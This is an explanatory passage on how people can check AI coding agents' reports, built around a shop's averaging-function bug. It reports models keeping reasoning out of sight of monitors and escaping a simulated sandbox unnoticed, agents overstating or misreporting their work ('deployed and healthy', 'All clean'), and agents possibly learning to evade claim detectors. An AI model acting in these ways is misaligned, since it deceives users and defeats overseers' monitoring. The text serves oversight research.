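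This source of evidence is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news account of their results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

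Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

The shop example shows why checks that people can rerun become more important as models get stronger. If the agent has to write "the crash comes from prices stored as text" before it can work out a repair, someone reading its reasoning could notice that this diagnosis ignores days without sales. A stronger model may reach the same wrong diagnosis without writing it down, which leaves the reader nothing to question. But anyone can still run the function on an empty list and see that it crashes.

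This argument applies only to claims about the finished work, not to everything an agent might do along the way. AISI also asked models to try to break out of a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor looked only at their actions. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards turned off. A test of the averaging function would pass whether or not the agent had also left its sandbox, so rerunning tests can't replace monitoring the agent's actions.

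Developers can also train models to be more open about their work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. A confession can help a person decide what to check, but a missing confession is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. OpenAI had also tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. The benchmark doesn't show whether those models had the same training or would have been worse without it.

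### What a checkable report contains

A better report from the agent in the shop might read:

> The daily average crashed on days without sales. It now stays blank instead. You can confirm this by running `python check_no_sales.py`, which fails on the old code and passes on the new code. I haven't tested days with only refunds, and I don't know whether you would prefer a zero to a blank.

The table lists the parts of such a report and the evidence for including each.

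| Part of the report | Why the reader needs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | To know what the agent says is true, and for which version and conditions | 69% of the disputed claims in SWE-chat overstated what the work achieved |
| The command to rerun | To get a result without relying on the agent's account | Users' own tests exposed false claims in individual sessions |
| What the check would have caught | To see which errors a pass argues against | Training on wrong repairs made acceptance by a test more reliable |
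| Proof that the check fails on broken work | To rule out a test that can't fail | Failing on the old code is useful but not enough to make a test reliable |
| What the agent left unchecked | To know where to look next | Most incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench gave no warning of the gap |

All of this evidence concerns false reports or the quality of tests, so it doesn't show that people who receive such a report make better decisions. Yang and colleagues recommend several of the same parts, but say that the effect on readers' decisions has yet to be tested. Sion and April also propose a detailed report, but their experiment did not produce one.

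An agent's report can be easier to oversee when it states exactly what was checked. In one SWE-chat session, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older version, and the new one had not started. Naming the version next to the result would have made the mismatch easier to see. In the plugin example, an accurate report would have claimed only that the plugin started with the stand-in, and noted that the agent had not checked whether it started in the real program.

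When an agent reports a command and its result, the reader should run the command on a clean copy of the project, because the agent may have changed something on its own machine that makes the check pass. The original output is weaker evidence but still useful to show. One agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the line was evidence only that the tool had run. A reader who saw the line next to the claim could have noticed the difference.

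An agent can tell reviewers which errors its check would have caught. In the shop example, it needs only one sentence to say that the check detects a crash or a printed number on a day without sales. For a larger change, the agent could list the deliberately altered versions of the code (mutants) that it tried and the ones its tests missed. Reviewers would learn more from this list than from the number of tests, though mutants made from the agent's own code seldom reveal a forgotten requirement.

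The agent's report should include the test's failing result on the old code and explain why it failed, so that the reader can see that the bug caused the failure. This evidence doesn't establish that the test's expected results are correct, as GPT-5.6 Sol's test for the Caddy web server showed.

Sion and April give an invented example of a report that lists what remains unchecked. It confirms that users can read only their own documents. The release is blocked because a customer who retries a payment after a timeout pays twice, and the report includes the sequence of requests that shows this. It also states that nobody has verified what happens when several servers handle retries at once, because the test environment can't reproduce that. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because there is no evidence on how to combine such different results into one number.

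An agent could protect itself by listing almost everything as unchecked. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any report-grading method on an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious account of the same work. The grader should give the work the same score in all three cases but rate the accurate account highest. A reward that only penalises false claims would encourage agents to leave out real progress.

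Software can supply some of the report without relying on the agent's memory or honesty. It can record which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and which version it tested, much as OverclaimBench does. A second model can then compare the written claims with this record. Yang and colleagues built such a detector with GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were right. When given a one-sentence request instead, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. The detector could help a reviewer decide what to look at first, but it misses some bad claims. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

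### Evidence that fits the reader and the task

A test file that helps a programmer may mean nothing to a shop owner who doesn't code. According to Wang and colleagues, experienced developers prefer to inspect the code in detail, while novices rely more on plain explanations and results they can see. Less experienced developers also report the largest productivity gains from AI tools and the most difficulty reviewing the output. They may need a different kind of evidence rather than more tests.

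Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should also choose evidence to suit the task. For a web page, this could be a preview for judging the design at a glance. For a program that processes data, it could be a short summary of the main steps, including how the program handles missing values. They present this as a direction for research and do not test whether it improves people's judgements.

When an agent's action could cause harm that is hard to undo, the person needs the evidence before the agent acts. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can undo the damage in the same way after an agent wrongly unlocks a front door.

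For the shop, the agent could print two daily summaries, one for an ordinary day and one for a day without sales. The owner would see whether the second one prints and whether a blank summary is acceptable. The programmer who maintains the shop's software would also want the test and the command, so that the next change to the function doesn't bring the crash back.
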